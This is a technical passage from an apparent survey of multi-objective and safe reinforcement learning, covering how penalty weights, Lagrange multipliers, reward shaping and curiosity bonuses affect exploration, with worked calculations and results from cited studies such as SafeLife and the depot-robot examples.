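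Policy-options agents make no step-by-step choices, so their results also show how much harm noisy estimates can do by themselves. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the agents found the best policy in only 14 of 20 trials on the original task, 13 on the swapped task and 10 on the delayed one. At that rate, the estimated success rate of a policy that succeeds 90% of the time typically varies by about 0.02, which is as large as its margin over the threshold. In one trial, a policy with a true success rate of 81% twice looked best after a lucky run.

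A designer may also be able to avoid the problem by letting the agent choose between policies at random at the start of each episode. In an example from Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, the agent would teleport out and fly back indirectly in 65% of episodes, and fly indirectly both ways in the rest. It would succeed 90.25% of the time with an average penalty of 13.2, which beats the best fixed policy on both objectives. They caution that some users will prefer consistent behaviour. Like Ding and colleagues, they also suggest policy-search methods, which adjust the whole policy at once and so avoid judging each step separately.

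### Exploring when actions have ranks but no scores

Softmax selection needs a number for each action, but some rules for comparing vectors only rank the actions. *gTLO* (2022) describes thresholded lexicographic ordering as one such rule, in which the chosen action must win a pairwise comparison against every other action.

Epsilon-greedy selection still works because it requires only the top-ranked action. With probability ε, the procedure in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* picks from all the actions, including any that miss the threshold. Otherwise, it follows the ranking. This matters when an agent must practise an action before the action can meet the threshold.

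How quickly ε falls also matters. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a family of agents learns the right policy under certain conditions. For the epsilon-greedy version, the proof requires ε to approach zero in every state, but slowly enough that its sum over time is infinite. Setting ε to 1/t on the t-th visit to a state meets both conditions. The schedule in Smith and colleagues' food, drink and gold experiment does not, because ε falls so fast that an agent would take only about 2,000 random actions even if training never ended. The proof covers agents that bring each objective to within a tolerance of its maximum, which is different from meeting a fixed threshold.

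A designer who wants to favour promising actions can turn the ranking into scores by counting how many other actions each one beats, as Smith and colleagues did. Suppose one action has a utility of 5 and another has −94 because it just misses a threshold. At a temperature of 1, softmax on the utilities would almost never select the second action, while softmax on the number of wins would select it 27% of the time, so the agent could find out whether its estimate was wrong. However, a disastrous action gets the same chance as one that is only slightly worse.

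The temperature needs to suit these scores. Ding and colleagues used a softmax variant for vectors and lowered its temperature from 10 to 2. If the variant also counts wins, an agent with three actions would still choose its second- or third-ranked action about half the time at the end of training. On the swapped version of Space Traders, about 6% of outward journeys would fail even if the agent ranked its actions correctly, well above the 2.2% failure rate that misleads MOSS.

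Vamplew, Dazeley and Foale (2017), in *Softmax exploration strategies for multiobjective reinforcement learning*, proposed two softmax rules for vector values and compared them with established methods on a set of benchmark tasks. A rule called softmax-epsilon, combined with optimistic initialisation, best balanced trying new actions with using known good ones. But the later work on interference identifies optimistic initialisation as a likely reason that an agent keeps changing its preferred action. A designer who uses optimistic initialisation with a curved utility function should give the agent a fixed rule for breaking ties, and check that the agent's preferences have stopped changing before ε gets close to zero.

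## Setting weights and penalties

A plain weighted sum avoids both thresholds and value function interference, but a larger weight can still change what an agent tries while it learns. It can penalize practice too heavily, or it can make the agent too sure of an early mistake. The two short calculations below illustrate these problems with simple models that leave out most of what happens in real training. The models predict different symptoms for the two problems, which need different repairs.

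### Deterrence: when practice doesn't pay

Suppose an attempt at a task succeeds with probability p and earns a reward of G when it does. It also causes c violations on average, such as breakages, and each violation costs a penalty of w. The attempt is worth

pG − wc

and standing still is worth 0. Let G = 10. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time and causes 0.5 violations per attempt expects 0.5 − 0.5w, so it does better to stand still once w exceeds 1. A skilled agent that succeeds 90% of the time and causes 0.1 violations expects 9 − 0.1w, which stays positive up to w = 90. For any weight between 1 and 90, acting is the right policy, but learning to act doesn't pay.

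The beginner gives up because its estimates reflect only its present skill, not the skill it would gain from practice. If p and c improve linearly from the beginner's values to the skilled agent's, an attempt breaks even 5% of the way there when w = 2, 36% when w = 10 and 86% when w = 50. Before that point, the agent practises only when exploration makes it act against its estimates.

An agent that stands still in this example at least commits no violations. If standing still also causes violations, a large weight on them can lead to more of them. Suppose the depot's overfull shelves drop 0.2 items per shift unless the robot tidies them. A beginner that tidies breaks 0.5 items per shift, and a skilled robot breaks 0.1. Tidying therefore adds 0.3 breakages per shift at first, so the beginner scores higher by standing still once w, the weight on breakages, exceeds about 1.7. The robot then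 keeps losing 0.2 items per shift when it could have learned to lose half as many.

### Premature certainty: when an early error looks settled

The other model concerns softmax selection. Suppose an unlucky start makes the wrong action look better than the right one by 0.5. A weight of w turns this gap into 0.5w, so at a temperature of 1 the agent picks the right action with probability 1/(1 + e^(0.5w)). This probability is 38% at a weight of 1 and 0.7% at a weight of 10, or about once in 150 choices. Raising an objective's weight can thus stop the agent from testing the actions that serve that objective. The depot's second robot, with its tenfold weight on deliveries, could have failed this way.

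The model holds the error fixed, which is realistic only when the agent underrates the better action. The agent has to try that action to correct its estimate, and the larger weight makes such trials rare. If the agent instead overrates the wrong action, it soon corrects the estimate because it takes that action often.

Epsilon-greedy agents escape this problem because their random actions don't depend on the size of the rewards. Agents with an entropy bonus don't escape it, since multiplying the rewards by ten while leaving the bonus alone has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the bonus by ten. Raising the temperature or the bonus in proportion to the rewards restores the original probabilities. (Training methods that normalise rewards, such as GRPO, change what a weight does in other ways.)

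A designer can tell deterrence from premature certainty by scaling up every objective's reward by the same factor. Deterrence stays the same, because pG and wc grow in proportion, but premature certainty gets worse.

### A tiny penalty that stopped learning

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports a collapse that closely matches the deterrence model. Agents had to cross a grid along an invisible path within 128 steps. Reaching the goal earned a reward of 1, and a step off the path reset the agent's position. The researchers trained six network architectures, five of them with memory, for 20 million steps with ten seeds each. The five with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes.

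They then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, and success fell to zero in all six architectures. An agent that stepped off the path 20 times and still reached the goal would score 1 − 20/128 = 0.84. But an agent that succeeds only 1% of the time averages a negative score if it steps off more than about once per episode. At 14% success, the average turns negative at about 18 steps off the path per episode (ignoring discounting).

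Over the last 80% of training, the median number of falls was zero and episodes ran to the full 128 steps. The policies still had high entropy because the agents chose at random among steps they had learned were safe. Premature certainty would have lowered the entropy, so the exploration failure was due to deterrence. A designer who monitored only entropy would have missed the problem. Exploration bonuses restored the two best architectures to between 55% and 60%.

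A similar penalty did not cause this damage in a task where the agent must remember an object and then choose between two corridors. Malegaonkar and colleagues explain that this task has no equivalent safe place to wait without penalty. Under the deterrence model, it may also matter that a guess at the junction is right half the time, so p is high from the start.

### Penalties that did not deter

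Which actions a penalty exempts matters at least as much as its size. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) used a version of mountain car with a deeper valley and a penalty of 1 on every step until the car escaped. The agent received the same penalty for standing still as for trying to escape, and exploration was no longer the bottleneck.

A penalty can even broaden exploration if it applies to actions that give the agent no new information. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compared two language-model agents in a search task, one of which had a penalty for invalid actions equal to 1/40 of the success reward. The penalised agent repeated fewer observations and covered much more of the environment. Its success rate rose above the other agent's only after the first 50 training steps, which suggests that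 the wider exploration came first.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026), a robot arm withstood much larger penalties. The arm had to reach a target past two pillars it could not see. At every step it lost reward in proportion to its distance from the target, so it kept losing reward if it stopped short. Hao raised the collision penalty from 0.2 to 5 and to 10, using 30 seeds at 0.2 and ten at each higher setting. The table gives the share of episodes in which the arm reached the target without a collision, first with pillars of the size used in training (30 mm radius) and then with thicker ones (55 mm).

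| Collision penalty | Gap to the pillar in training | Safe success, 30 mm | Safe success, 55 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |

The largest penalty cut collisions from 6.5% to 1.0% of episodes at the training size, but it did not reliably teach the arm to keep its distance. Only two of the ten arms succeeded in at least half their episodes with the thickest pillars. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm is 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, so multiplying it by 50 gives the arm no information about distance. When Hao penalised closeness instead, the gap grew to 47.9 mm and safe success with the thickest pillars rose to 89.4%. Hao adds that an even larger collision penalty might have outweighed the reward for reaching the target, but did not test one.

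*Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) provides the clearest case of a heavy penalty damaging its own objective. A group of agents had to collect data and then move to set end positions. They took 27.8 steps on average with no penalty for failing to finish, 105.8 with a large penalty, and 18.1 with a penalty that was adjusted during training. Each average covers 30 runs, from ten seeds and three sets of hyperparameters. The large penalty is unlikely to have discouraged the agents from acting, because an idle agent also fails to finish and is penalized. One possible cause is that nearly all early attempts received the same large penalty, which hid the differences between better and worse ones, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

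### Penalising side effects in SafeLife

SafeLife is a grid game in which patterns of living cells grow and die by the rules of Conway's Game of Life. The agent has to create or remove certain patterns and then reach an exit, and should leave the other patterns alone. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) trained agents with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state, and slowly raised the penalty to its full value during training. The table gives the share of the task each agent completed, then its side effects on the patterns it should have left alone (0 is best).

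| Full penalty | Creating patterns | Removing patterns | Removing patterns amid random growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48, then 0.35 | 0.76, then 0.27 | 0.76, then 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.48, then 0.33 | 0.70, then 0.21 | 0.70, then 0.23 |
| 1.0 | 0.42, then 0.21 | 0.70, then 0.19 | 0.29, then 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.26, then 0.13 | 0.49, then 0.12 | 0.01, then 0.01 |
| 2.0 | 0.27, then 0.13 | 0.53, then 0.10 | – |

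In the two static tasks, a penalty of 1.0 clearly reduced side effects, with a modest loss of performance. Larger penalties pushed the agents towards doing nothing, much as thresholds did in Breakable Bottles. With random growth, a penalty of 1.5 led the agent to do almost nothing, even though the penalty had started small.

Results were worse on the navigation task, where agents trained with a penalty reached the exit less often and also had higher side effect scores. Without a penalty, the agent reached the exit in 64% of episodes and had a side effect score of 0.62. With a penalty of only 0.1, it reached the exit in 6.7% of episodes and scored 0.65, and with 0.2 it reached the exit in 3.4% and scored 0.75. The rise in side effects may be chance, because the scores vary widely between episodes and come from few agents, but the penalty clearly did not make the agents safer.

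Wainwright and Eckersley attribute the failure to the penalty. Randomly growing cells change regardless of what the agent does, so each new level soon brings a large penalty. An agent that trains on successive levels therefore has a reason not to finish the current one, which is a specification fault. They also think the penalty's apparent randomness obscured the task reward, which would be an update failure. The score comparison test could distinguish between the two.

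In *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021) examined whether more training makes agents safer when the reward includes no penalty for side effects. They trained SafeLife agents to create patterns, comparing a deep Q-network (DQN) with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and tested every agent on 13,000 levels of varying difficulty.

| Agent | Training steps | Levels passed | Side effects | Exploration during testing |
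|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 5 million | 4.3% | 0.229 | 0.069 |
| DQN | 10 million | 9.8% | 0.268 | 0.110 |
| DQN | 30 million | 29.9% | 0.247 | 0.121 |
| PPO | 5 million | 68.2% | 0.324 | 0.205 |
| PPO | 10 million | 67.8% | 0.241 | 0.130 |
| PPO | 30 million | 70.9% | 0.243 | 0.148 |
| Random | – | 9.7% | 0.688 | 0.347 |

The DQN agent became seven times as likely to pass a level, but its side effects barely changed. The agent with the fewest side effects passed fewer levels than random actions did, so its low side-effect score reflects how little it did. A designer who judged safety by side effects alone would have picked the least useful agent in the study.

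In the PPO results, side effects were highest in episodes with moderate rewards and low when the agent earned either no reward or nearly all of it. Burden and colleagues suggest that the agent only partly knows what to do in the moderate-reward episodes. If the same pattern holds over the course of training, the deterrence model needs correcting, because violations would rise before they fall. An agent could then get through early training without trouble and give up later, when it is active enough to do damage but not skilled enough to avoid it.

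### Letting the training program set the penalty

A designer who knows how many violations are acceptable can fix that number and let the training program find the weight. The weight is then a Lagrange multiplier, λ. The agent maximises its return minus λ times its violations, and after each round of training the program updates the multiplier, here in the form given in OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*:

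λ ← max(λ + η(C − d), 0)

C is the average number of violations, d is the limit and η is the step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

If the beginner from the deterrence model makes one attempt per episode, with a limit of 0.1 violations, η = 0.1 and λ starting at 0, the multiplier rises by 0.04 per update and passes 1 after 25 updates. If the agent hasn't improved by then, it stops trying, its violations fall to zero, and λ falls by 0.01 per update until attempting the task is worthwhile again. In the long run, the agent attempts the task in about one round out of five, which averages 0.1 violations. A fixed penalty of 2 would have stopped it permanently, so the multiplier allows some practice, as long as the policy stays random enough for the agent to start trying again.

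The starting value matters a lot. If λ starts at 50, it takes 4,900 updates to fall to 1, and training may end first. According to OmniSafe, a large initial multiplier or step size can reduce the agent's reward, while small ones can allow violations. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports the same sensitivity to the step size in two widely used methods.

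The multiplier also reacts late. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a multiplier at zero stays there until average violations pass the limit, and can then lag behind the policy. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the resulting swings to an update rule that responds only to accumulated violations. Its PID version also responds to the current excess and to how fast violations are rising. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer controller that reduced violations by up to 74% in the paper's own tests.

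Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran the most thorough weight sweep in this area. They trained simulated robots on eight tasks with 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, using ten seeds each. They compared the best fixed multiplier for a given limit with the standard update and with a PID update with its rate-of-rise term switched off. All agents trained for 35 million steps. The table shows the average return, then the average violation cost, for some of the tasks.

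| Task and cost limit | Fixed multiplier | Standard update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, limit 10 | 5.80, then 8.49 | 6.62, then 9.06 | 22.34, then 27.47 |
| Reach a goal, limit 25 | 23.80, then 25.48 | 22.83, then 25.52 | 24.73, then 30.84 |
| Press a button, limit 10 | 0.28, then 11.39 | 0.47, then 7.78 | 3.83, then 15.56 |
| Four-legged walker, limit 25 | −2,602, then 0.52 | 3,387, then 27.75 | 3,332, then 18.60 |

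No method was best in every task. In the goal task with a limit of 10, the PID update earned more than three times the return of the other methods, but only by exceeding the limit almost threefold. In the walker task, it was the only method with both a high return and a cost below the limit. The fixed multiplier almost eliminated violations there, but its return was very poor on average and varied enormously between seeds.

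On all eight tasks in the sweep, the average cost fell as the multiplier rose. Heavier penalties therefore helped their own objective on average, but they lowered the return. This counts against any general claim that a large weight harms the objective it protects, at least in tasks where an agent can avoid violations by doing less.

The low returns don't show whether the agents stopped exploring, because the button task may offer little reward within a cost limit of 10. Spoor and colleagues also rescaled the updates, giving the return a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the cost the rest. The return's weight is half at λ = 1 but only 9% at λ = 10, so a large multiplier also weakened the learning signal for the task.

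*Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained agents on data recorded beforehand, so they did no exploring. With the multiplier capped at 2, a simulated drone's cost was 13 times the limit. A cap of 5 reduced it to 0.23 times the limit, and a cap of 10 reduced it to zero. In a task where costs were already low, however, the larger caps could reduce the reward. Some of the reward lost under heavy penalties is therefore not due to a lack of exploration.

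### Introducing a penalty gradually

Under the deterrence model, a penalty works best if it grows with the agent's skill. An attempt is worthwhile to the agent up to a penalty weight of pG/c. In the example, this limit is 1 for a beginner, 6.6 a quarter of the way to full skill, 16 halfway and 90 at full skill. A weight that stays below this limit as the agent improves never deters it, even if the final weight would have stopped a beginner immediately.

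There is little direct evidence for such schedules. In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024), the algorithm learned the multipliers, which grew during training. The controller first followed power demand and broke its temperature limits, then learned to respect them, and ended with fewer violations than controllers with fixed multipliers. But a learned multiplier differs from a fixed one in its final value as well as its timing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule. Wainwright and Eckersley raised their penalties slowly and still got inactive agents, but they did not report results for the same penalties applied from the start.

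A schedule can also fail by teaching the agent a careless method first. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with 0.5 violations per attempt earns a positive average return at any weight below 18, so it has little incentive to avoid violations while the weight is small. If the weight then jumps to 30, the agent may stop acting altogether, because it no longer explores enough to discover a careful method.

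### When violations during training do real harm

All this assumes that mistakes early in training are acceptable. Yang (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argues that unsafe trial and error is unacceptable in many real tasks, such as robot navigation, and that good enough simulators don't always exist. A small starting penalty makes the violations the designer wants to prevent more likely. *Enhanced Penalty-based Bidirectional Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) similarly argues that withholding a reward isn't enough, because an agent may still run a red light if that is a useful shortcut.

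A heavy penalty from the start can work. In one test on a walking robot, *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) found that only one fixed weighting, a well-chosen penalty, kept the robot within its limits throughout learning.

Giving up can be the right decision. Suppose the true harm of each violation equals 50 units of reward, and the agent needs 1,000 attempts to improve steadily from beginner to skilled. It then loses about 10,250 units in total during practice. A skilled attempt gains 9 − 5 = 4 units, so the agent needs about 2,560 of them to make up the loss. If it will make only 1,000 skilled attempts, it is better off not practicing at all.

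But a penalty is a poor safeguard during training, because the agent has to cause violations before it can learn from them. The better reply is to make the beginner less clumsy. An agent that starts with a 50% chance of success and 0.2 violations per attempt profits up to a weight of 25, where the original beginner stopped at 1. Designers can get there in several ways:

- **A safe starting policy.** The agent starts from a hand-written controller or a policy trained in simulation. According to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025), some methods with formal guarantees require a starting policy that already satisfies the constraints. The null policy often does, but it gives the agent no practice, so the starting policy should also do some useful work.
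- **A separate exploration policy.** Yang trains one policy only to explore, in a controlled setting where violations are tolerable. It gets no task reward and tries to visit as many different states as it safely can, so no task weight can discourage it.
- **Guided exploration.** When the real task begins, Yang's exploration policy acts as a guide. It helps choose the actions and pulls the new policy towards its own behaviour while the new policy is unreliable, and its influence then fades. In Yang's tests, the guide made learning both safer and faster.
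- **A separate safety agent.** *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) takes the SafeLife penalty out of the task agent's reward and uses it to train a second agent that specialises in avoiding side effects.

Yang's approach moves the dangerous practice to a place where it does less harm, so the designer needs to have such a place. A guide can also be so cautious that it never approaches the shelves, in which case the robot that follows it won't learn to pick up parcels until the guide's influence fades.

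### Choosing a weight and its schedule

1. **Decide whether violations in training matter.** If they do real harm, find a safe starting policy or a guide before choosing any weight.
2. **Measure the range.** Record the success rate and violations of an untrained agent and of a reference policy that does the job well, then calculate pG/c for each. If standing still also causes violations, subtract those from c first. A weight above the reference policy's value makes that policy worse than standing still, which is a specification fault.
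3. **Sweep fixed weights.** Run a weight sweep, then choose from the results by a rule set in advance. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets an upper bound at the largest weight up to which the return stays above 75% of its unpenalised level. Among the weights up to that bound whose return isn't clearly below the unpenalised one, it picks the one with the fewest violations. This rule puts the task first. If the designer has a firm limit on violations, the order should be reversed: discard every weight that breaks the limit, then pick the highest return.
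4. **Choose how the weight rises.** If the chosen weight is below the untrained agent's pG/c, use it from the start. Otherwise start lower and raise it as the measured pG/c rises, keeping it at, say, half that value. With a firm limit, a Lagrange multiplier can do this automatically if it starts near zero and has a cap below the reference policy's pG/c.
5. **Adjust the randomness too.** Whenever the weighted rewards grow, raise the softmax temperature or entropy bonus in proportion, so that the larger weight doesn't also make the agent more certain.
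6. **Count attempts.** Log how often the agent tries the task, along with its success rate and violations per attempt. If attempts fall before success has risen, lower the weight and let the agent practise for longer.
7. **Test the schedule against its final weight.** Train agents with the final weight from the first step, using the same seeds and number of steps. If they do just as well, the schedule is unnecessary. If both groups stop acting, the final weight is probably too high or the agents need a better start.

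## Adding shaping rewards and curiosity bonuses

A designer can increase the reward for practice instead of lowering a penalty. A depot robot that has just started learning rarely completes a delivery, so it rarely earns the delivery reward. The designer could also reward it for reaching the right shelf or gripping a parcel. In this method, called reward shaping, the agent receives R + F at each step, where R is the original reward and F is the extra one.

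Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. When they gave the agent an extra reward for progress towards the goal, it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward again on every lap. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, instead describe the extra reward as being for staying balanced. In both accounts, the agent can keep collecting the reward without reaching the goal.

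The same thing could happen at the depot. If the robot earns 1 each time it reaches a shelf, stepping away and back 100 times earns 100, while eight deliveries at 10 each earn only 80. The best policy then makes no deliveries, even though the designer added the shelf reward to increase them.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that lack a particular form. To use that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. A step from s to s′ then earns

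F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the agent's own discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a state with a higher potential and pays the gain back when it leaves.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot passes through states with potentials of 2, 5 and 3 before the episode ends in a state with a potential of 0. The shaping rewards are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, then 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3, then 0 − 3 = −3. With discounting, they add up to 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2, which is the negative of the first state's potential.

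The 5 and the 3 have no effect on the total because each enters it twice. The robot gains γ^(t+1)Φ(s) when it arrives in a state at time t + 1, and loses exactly the same amount when it leaves. After H steps, only the two ends remain:

γ^H Φ(s_H) − Φ(s_0)

If the final potential is zero, shaping changes every policy's return by −Φ(s_0). The agent can't choose its starting state, so this amount is the same for all policies and the best policy doesn't change.

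The cancellation fails if F uses the wrong discount factor. Suppose the designer leaves γ out of F but the agent discounts by 0.9. A trip from a potential of 0 to 1 and back then earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, so the agent can again gain reward by looping.

It also fails if the final potential varies. Without discounting, a robot that ends its shift beside a shelf with a potential of 5 keeps the 5, even if it has delivered nothing. Mannion and colleagues suggest adding one more step at the end of each episode, into a dummy state with a potential of zero. The agent earns no ordinary reward for this step but loses its last potential.

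Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of change except rescaling the rewards can make the agent learn a suboptimal policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that are safe for a given task.

The guarantee doesn't cover how fast the agent learns. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one whose Q-values start at the potentials. Shaping is therefore an initial guess at each state's value. The agent has to explore to correct a bad guess, and if ε reaches zero before the guess is corrected, the agent can finish with a poor policy despite the guarantee.

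The guarantee also preserves the designer's mistakes. If standing still is optimal under the chosen weights, it is still optimal after potential-based shaping.

### Shaping several objectives

Mannion and colleagues extended the proof to vector rewards. The designer can give each objective its own potential, which shifts every policy's return on that objective by the same amount. Shaping therefore doesn't change which policies dominate others, so the same policies make up the Pareto front. The proof assumes that all policies start from the same state, that F uses the agent's discount factor, and that the final potential is zero.

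The proof also covers a single shaping reward that the designer adds after combining the objectives. Mannion and colleagues expect separate potentials to suit objectives with little correlation and a shared potential to suit objectives that rise and fall together, but they leave the question open. The choice also affects the size of the shaping reward, because a weighted sum multiplies each separate shaping reward by its objective's weight.

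The researchers tested the theory on Deep Sea Treasure and on a version whose treasure values make the Pareto front convex. They trained Q-learning agents on a weighted sum of the objectives at 100 weight settings and repeated each experiment 30 times. Some agents had a good potential function, which was highest near the most valuable treasures, while others had a misleading one that drew them towards a corner far from any treasure.

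The final results matched the proof. In the original task, agents with the good potential, the misleading potential or no shaping all ended with only the nearest and most distant treasures. Agents with the good potential also found intermediate treasures during training but later gave them up, as they should under a weighted sum. In the convex version, all three groups found all ten solutions. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping Preserves Pareto Optimal Policies*, a short summary by Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, reports that they did so by episode 1,200. The good potential sped up learning and the misleading one slowed it down. However, the good potential applied only to the treasure reward, so its effect weakened as the weight on treasure fell, while the misleading one applied in full at every weight.

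The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping preserves the set of Nash equilibria (combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing its policy alone), but it can change which one the agents reach. Mannion and colleagues showed this with nine agents that each controlled a power generator, while a tenth generator covered any shortfall. They changed only the potential and kept the weights on cost, emissions and broken operating limits fixed. The table shows average totals over 240,000 simulated hours after training.

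| Potential favours | Cost ($ billion) | Emissions (billion lb) |
|---|---|---|
| High output | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| A mix of high and low output | 28.0 | 3.82 |
| No shaping | 28.2 | 4.06 |
| Low output | 29.6 | 5.68 |

The potential that favoured low output raised emissions by 40%. With 24-hour episodes, the same potential sped up the agents' early learning but led to the worst final results. The best potential for cost was not the best for emissions, so with several agents, shaping can favour one objective even when the weights stay the same.

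### How a curved transform breaks the guarantee

Potential-based rewards cancel only if the agent adds them up unchanged. Suppose a robot takes a step that raises its potential by 1, then steps back. Without discounting, it earns +1 and −1, which sum to 0. If the designer applies ELA to each step's reward, the +1 becomes 0.63 and the −1 becomes −1.72, so the robot gets −1.09 for the round trip, compared with 0 for standing still.

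The shaping reward now punishes exploratory detours, and the penalty grows faster than the reward. The net penalty for the round trip is 0.01 if the step changes the potential by 0.1, and 18.1 if it changes the potential by 3. A designer who triples the shaping reward to encourage exploration would make the penalty for this detour about 17 times as large. Other curves have the same problem. The penalty for the original trip is 1.03 under SFELLA and 2 under SEBA, which loses the sign.

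The final deduction can be even more harmful. Suppose the robot raises its potential from 0 to 5 in five equal steps, then runs out of time and loses all 5 at once. Under ELA, the five gains contribute 3.16 in total, and the loss contributes −147.

This problem arises when the designer transforms each step's reward. If the transform applies to the value of the whole return instead, the +1 and −1 cancel first, leaving only a shift of −Φ(s_0). This constant can change the ranking under a curve, though not under a weighted sum. Under MORE or ELA, a starting potential of 5 has the same effect as a C-MORE target of 5, so the designer would accidentally give that objective extra priority. Setting the potential to zero at the start as well as the end prevents this.

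An agent that applies a curve to its Q-values needs a further precaution, because Q-values cover only future rewards. In a state with a potential of 3, shaping lowers the Q-value of every action by 3. Suppose a careful action has Q-values of 1 for deliveries and 0 for breakages, and a risky action has 2 and −0.5. ELA gives them utilities of 0.63 and 0.22, so the agent chooses the careful action. If shaping lowers both delivery values by 3, the utilities become −6.39 and −2.37, and the agent chooses the risky one.

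Adding past rewards to the state, as Vamplew and Foale describe, also solves this problem, as long as those rewards include shaping rewards. The agent has already received the 3 missing from its Q-values, so its past rewards and Q-values again add up to the correct total.

A designer who has to transform each step's reward can add the shaping reward F after the transform. The proof for combined rewards then applies, but it shows only that F preserves the best policy for the transformed rewards. That policy may not be the one the designer wants, since *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* shows that a single reward per step cannot express most multi-objective tasks.

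### Curiosity as a separate objective

A curiosity bonus rewards the agent for visiting states it has rarely seen. Designers usually add it to the task reward. The bonus is never subtracted later, so it can change which policy is best.

Al-Husaini and Rolf object that curiosity can conflict with more urgent needs, as when a drone runs out of battery while looking for new charging stations. They compared a weighted sum that included curiosity with C-MORE, which treated curiosity as a separate, lower-priority objective. C-MORE had a target of 5 for each basic need and 0 for curiosity. It applied its curve to the expected returns rather than to each step's reward, so it avoided the problem with detours.

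The agents had two basic needs, energy and physical health, and each move used 0.1 energy. They started in an enclosed corner with a few small resources. Three richer locations lay farther away, among other locations that did damage. Al-Husaini and Rolf used a 7 × 7 grid and a 7 × 20 grid, and on each they tested adding the two needs together and keeping them separate. They ran each method ten times for 100,000 steps. The table shows the share of steps at which the total reward for a need was significantly negative.

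| Grid and needs | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|
| Small, needs added together | 43.8% | 1.1% |
| Small, separate needs | energy 96.5%, health 6.8% | energy 1.7%, health 1.4% |
| Large, needs added together | 91.4% | 2.2% |
| Large, separate needs | energy 96.8%, health 57.5% | energy 9.9%, health 2.2% |

C-MORE achieved this without exploring less. On the small grid, its agents found the three rich locations faster and more consistently than the weighted-sum agents did. On the large grid, the two groups of agents found them about equally well.

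Al-Husaini and Rolf did not report a sweep over the weight on curiosity, so a smaller weight might have closed much of the gap. The size of the bonus is also unclear. With the constants they give, their formula always produces a bonus above 7.5 per step, which would be far larger than the energy cost of a move. But they also report negative curiosity totals, which the formula can't produce, so they must have used a different version. If the bonus was that large, the weighted-sum agents may have neglected their energy because doing so scored higher, which would be a specification fault.

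Giving curiosity a low priority could also backfire, because curiosity then counts for very little until an agent has met its basic needs. Agents in these grids could first meet their needs from resources near the start, but if every resource lay in unexplored territory, the same priority could discourage an agent from looking for energy. Conditioned rewards in language-model training, which are given for one objective only once another is satisfied, could carry a similar risk.

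### A mountain car that stayed put

The most direct evidence on shaping in multi-objective mountain car comes from an undergraduate project by Gupta (2024), *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Deep Q-network agents had 200 steps to escape the valley, with one penalty for time and one for accelerating in each direction. They learned to stay still. Gupta then merged the two acceleration penalties into one and put 95% of the weight on time, but the car didn't move even after a million training steps.

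Gupta describes this as a local optimum, meaning the agent settled on a policy that beats similar ones but isn't the best overall. The undiscounted scores support that view. The agent loses 0.95 points per step for staying still and 1 point for driving, so a car that never moves scores −190, while one that drives constantly and escapes in 120 steps scores −120.

But the agents trained with a discount factor of 0.9, which reverses the ranking. Staying still scores −9.5 and the 120-step escape scores −10.0. Driving less would not make escape the better choice, because even a single push adds an immediate penalty of 0.05, while escaping 50 steps later avoids slightly less than that after discounting. Even Gupta's fastest agents in later tests took 111 steps on average, so staying still was almost certainly optimal, and neither more exploration nor potential-based shaping would have helped. With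 a discount factor of 0.99, the 120-step escape would score −70.1 and staying still would score −82.3.

Gupta next replaced the acceleration penalty with a reward for velocity, which was positive when the car moved forwards and negative when it moved backwards. The car accelerated forwards at every step and never escaped. With a reward for speed in either direction, the car escaped in average times of 111 to 178 steps across 11 weight settings.

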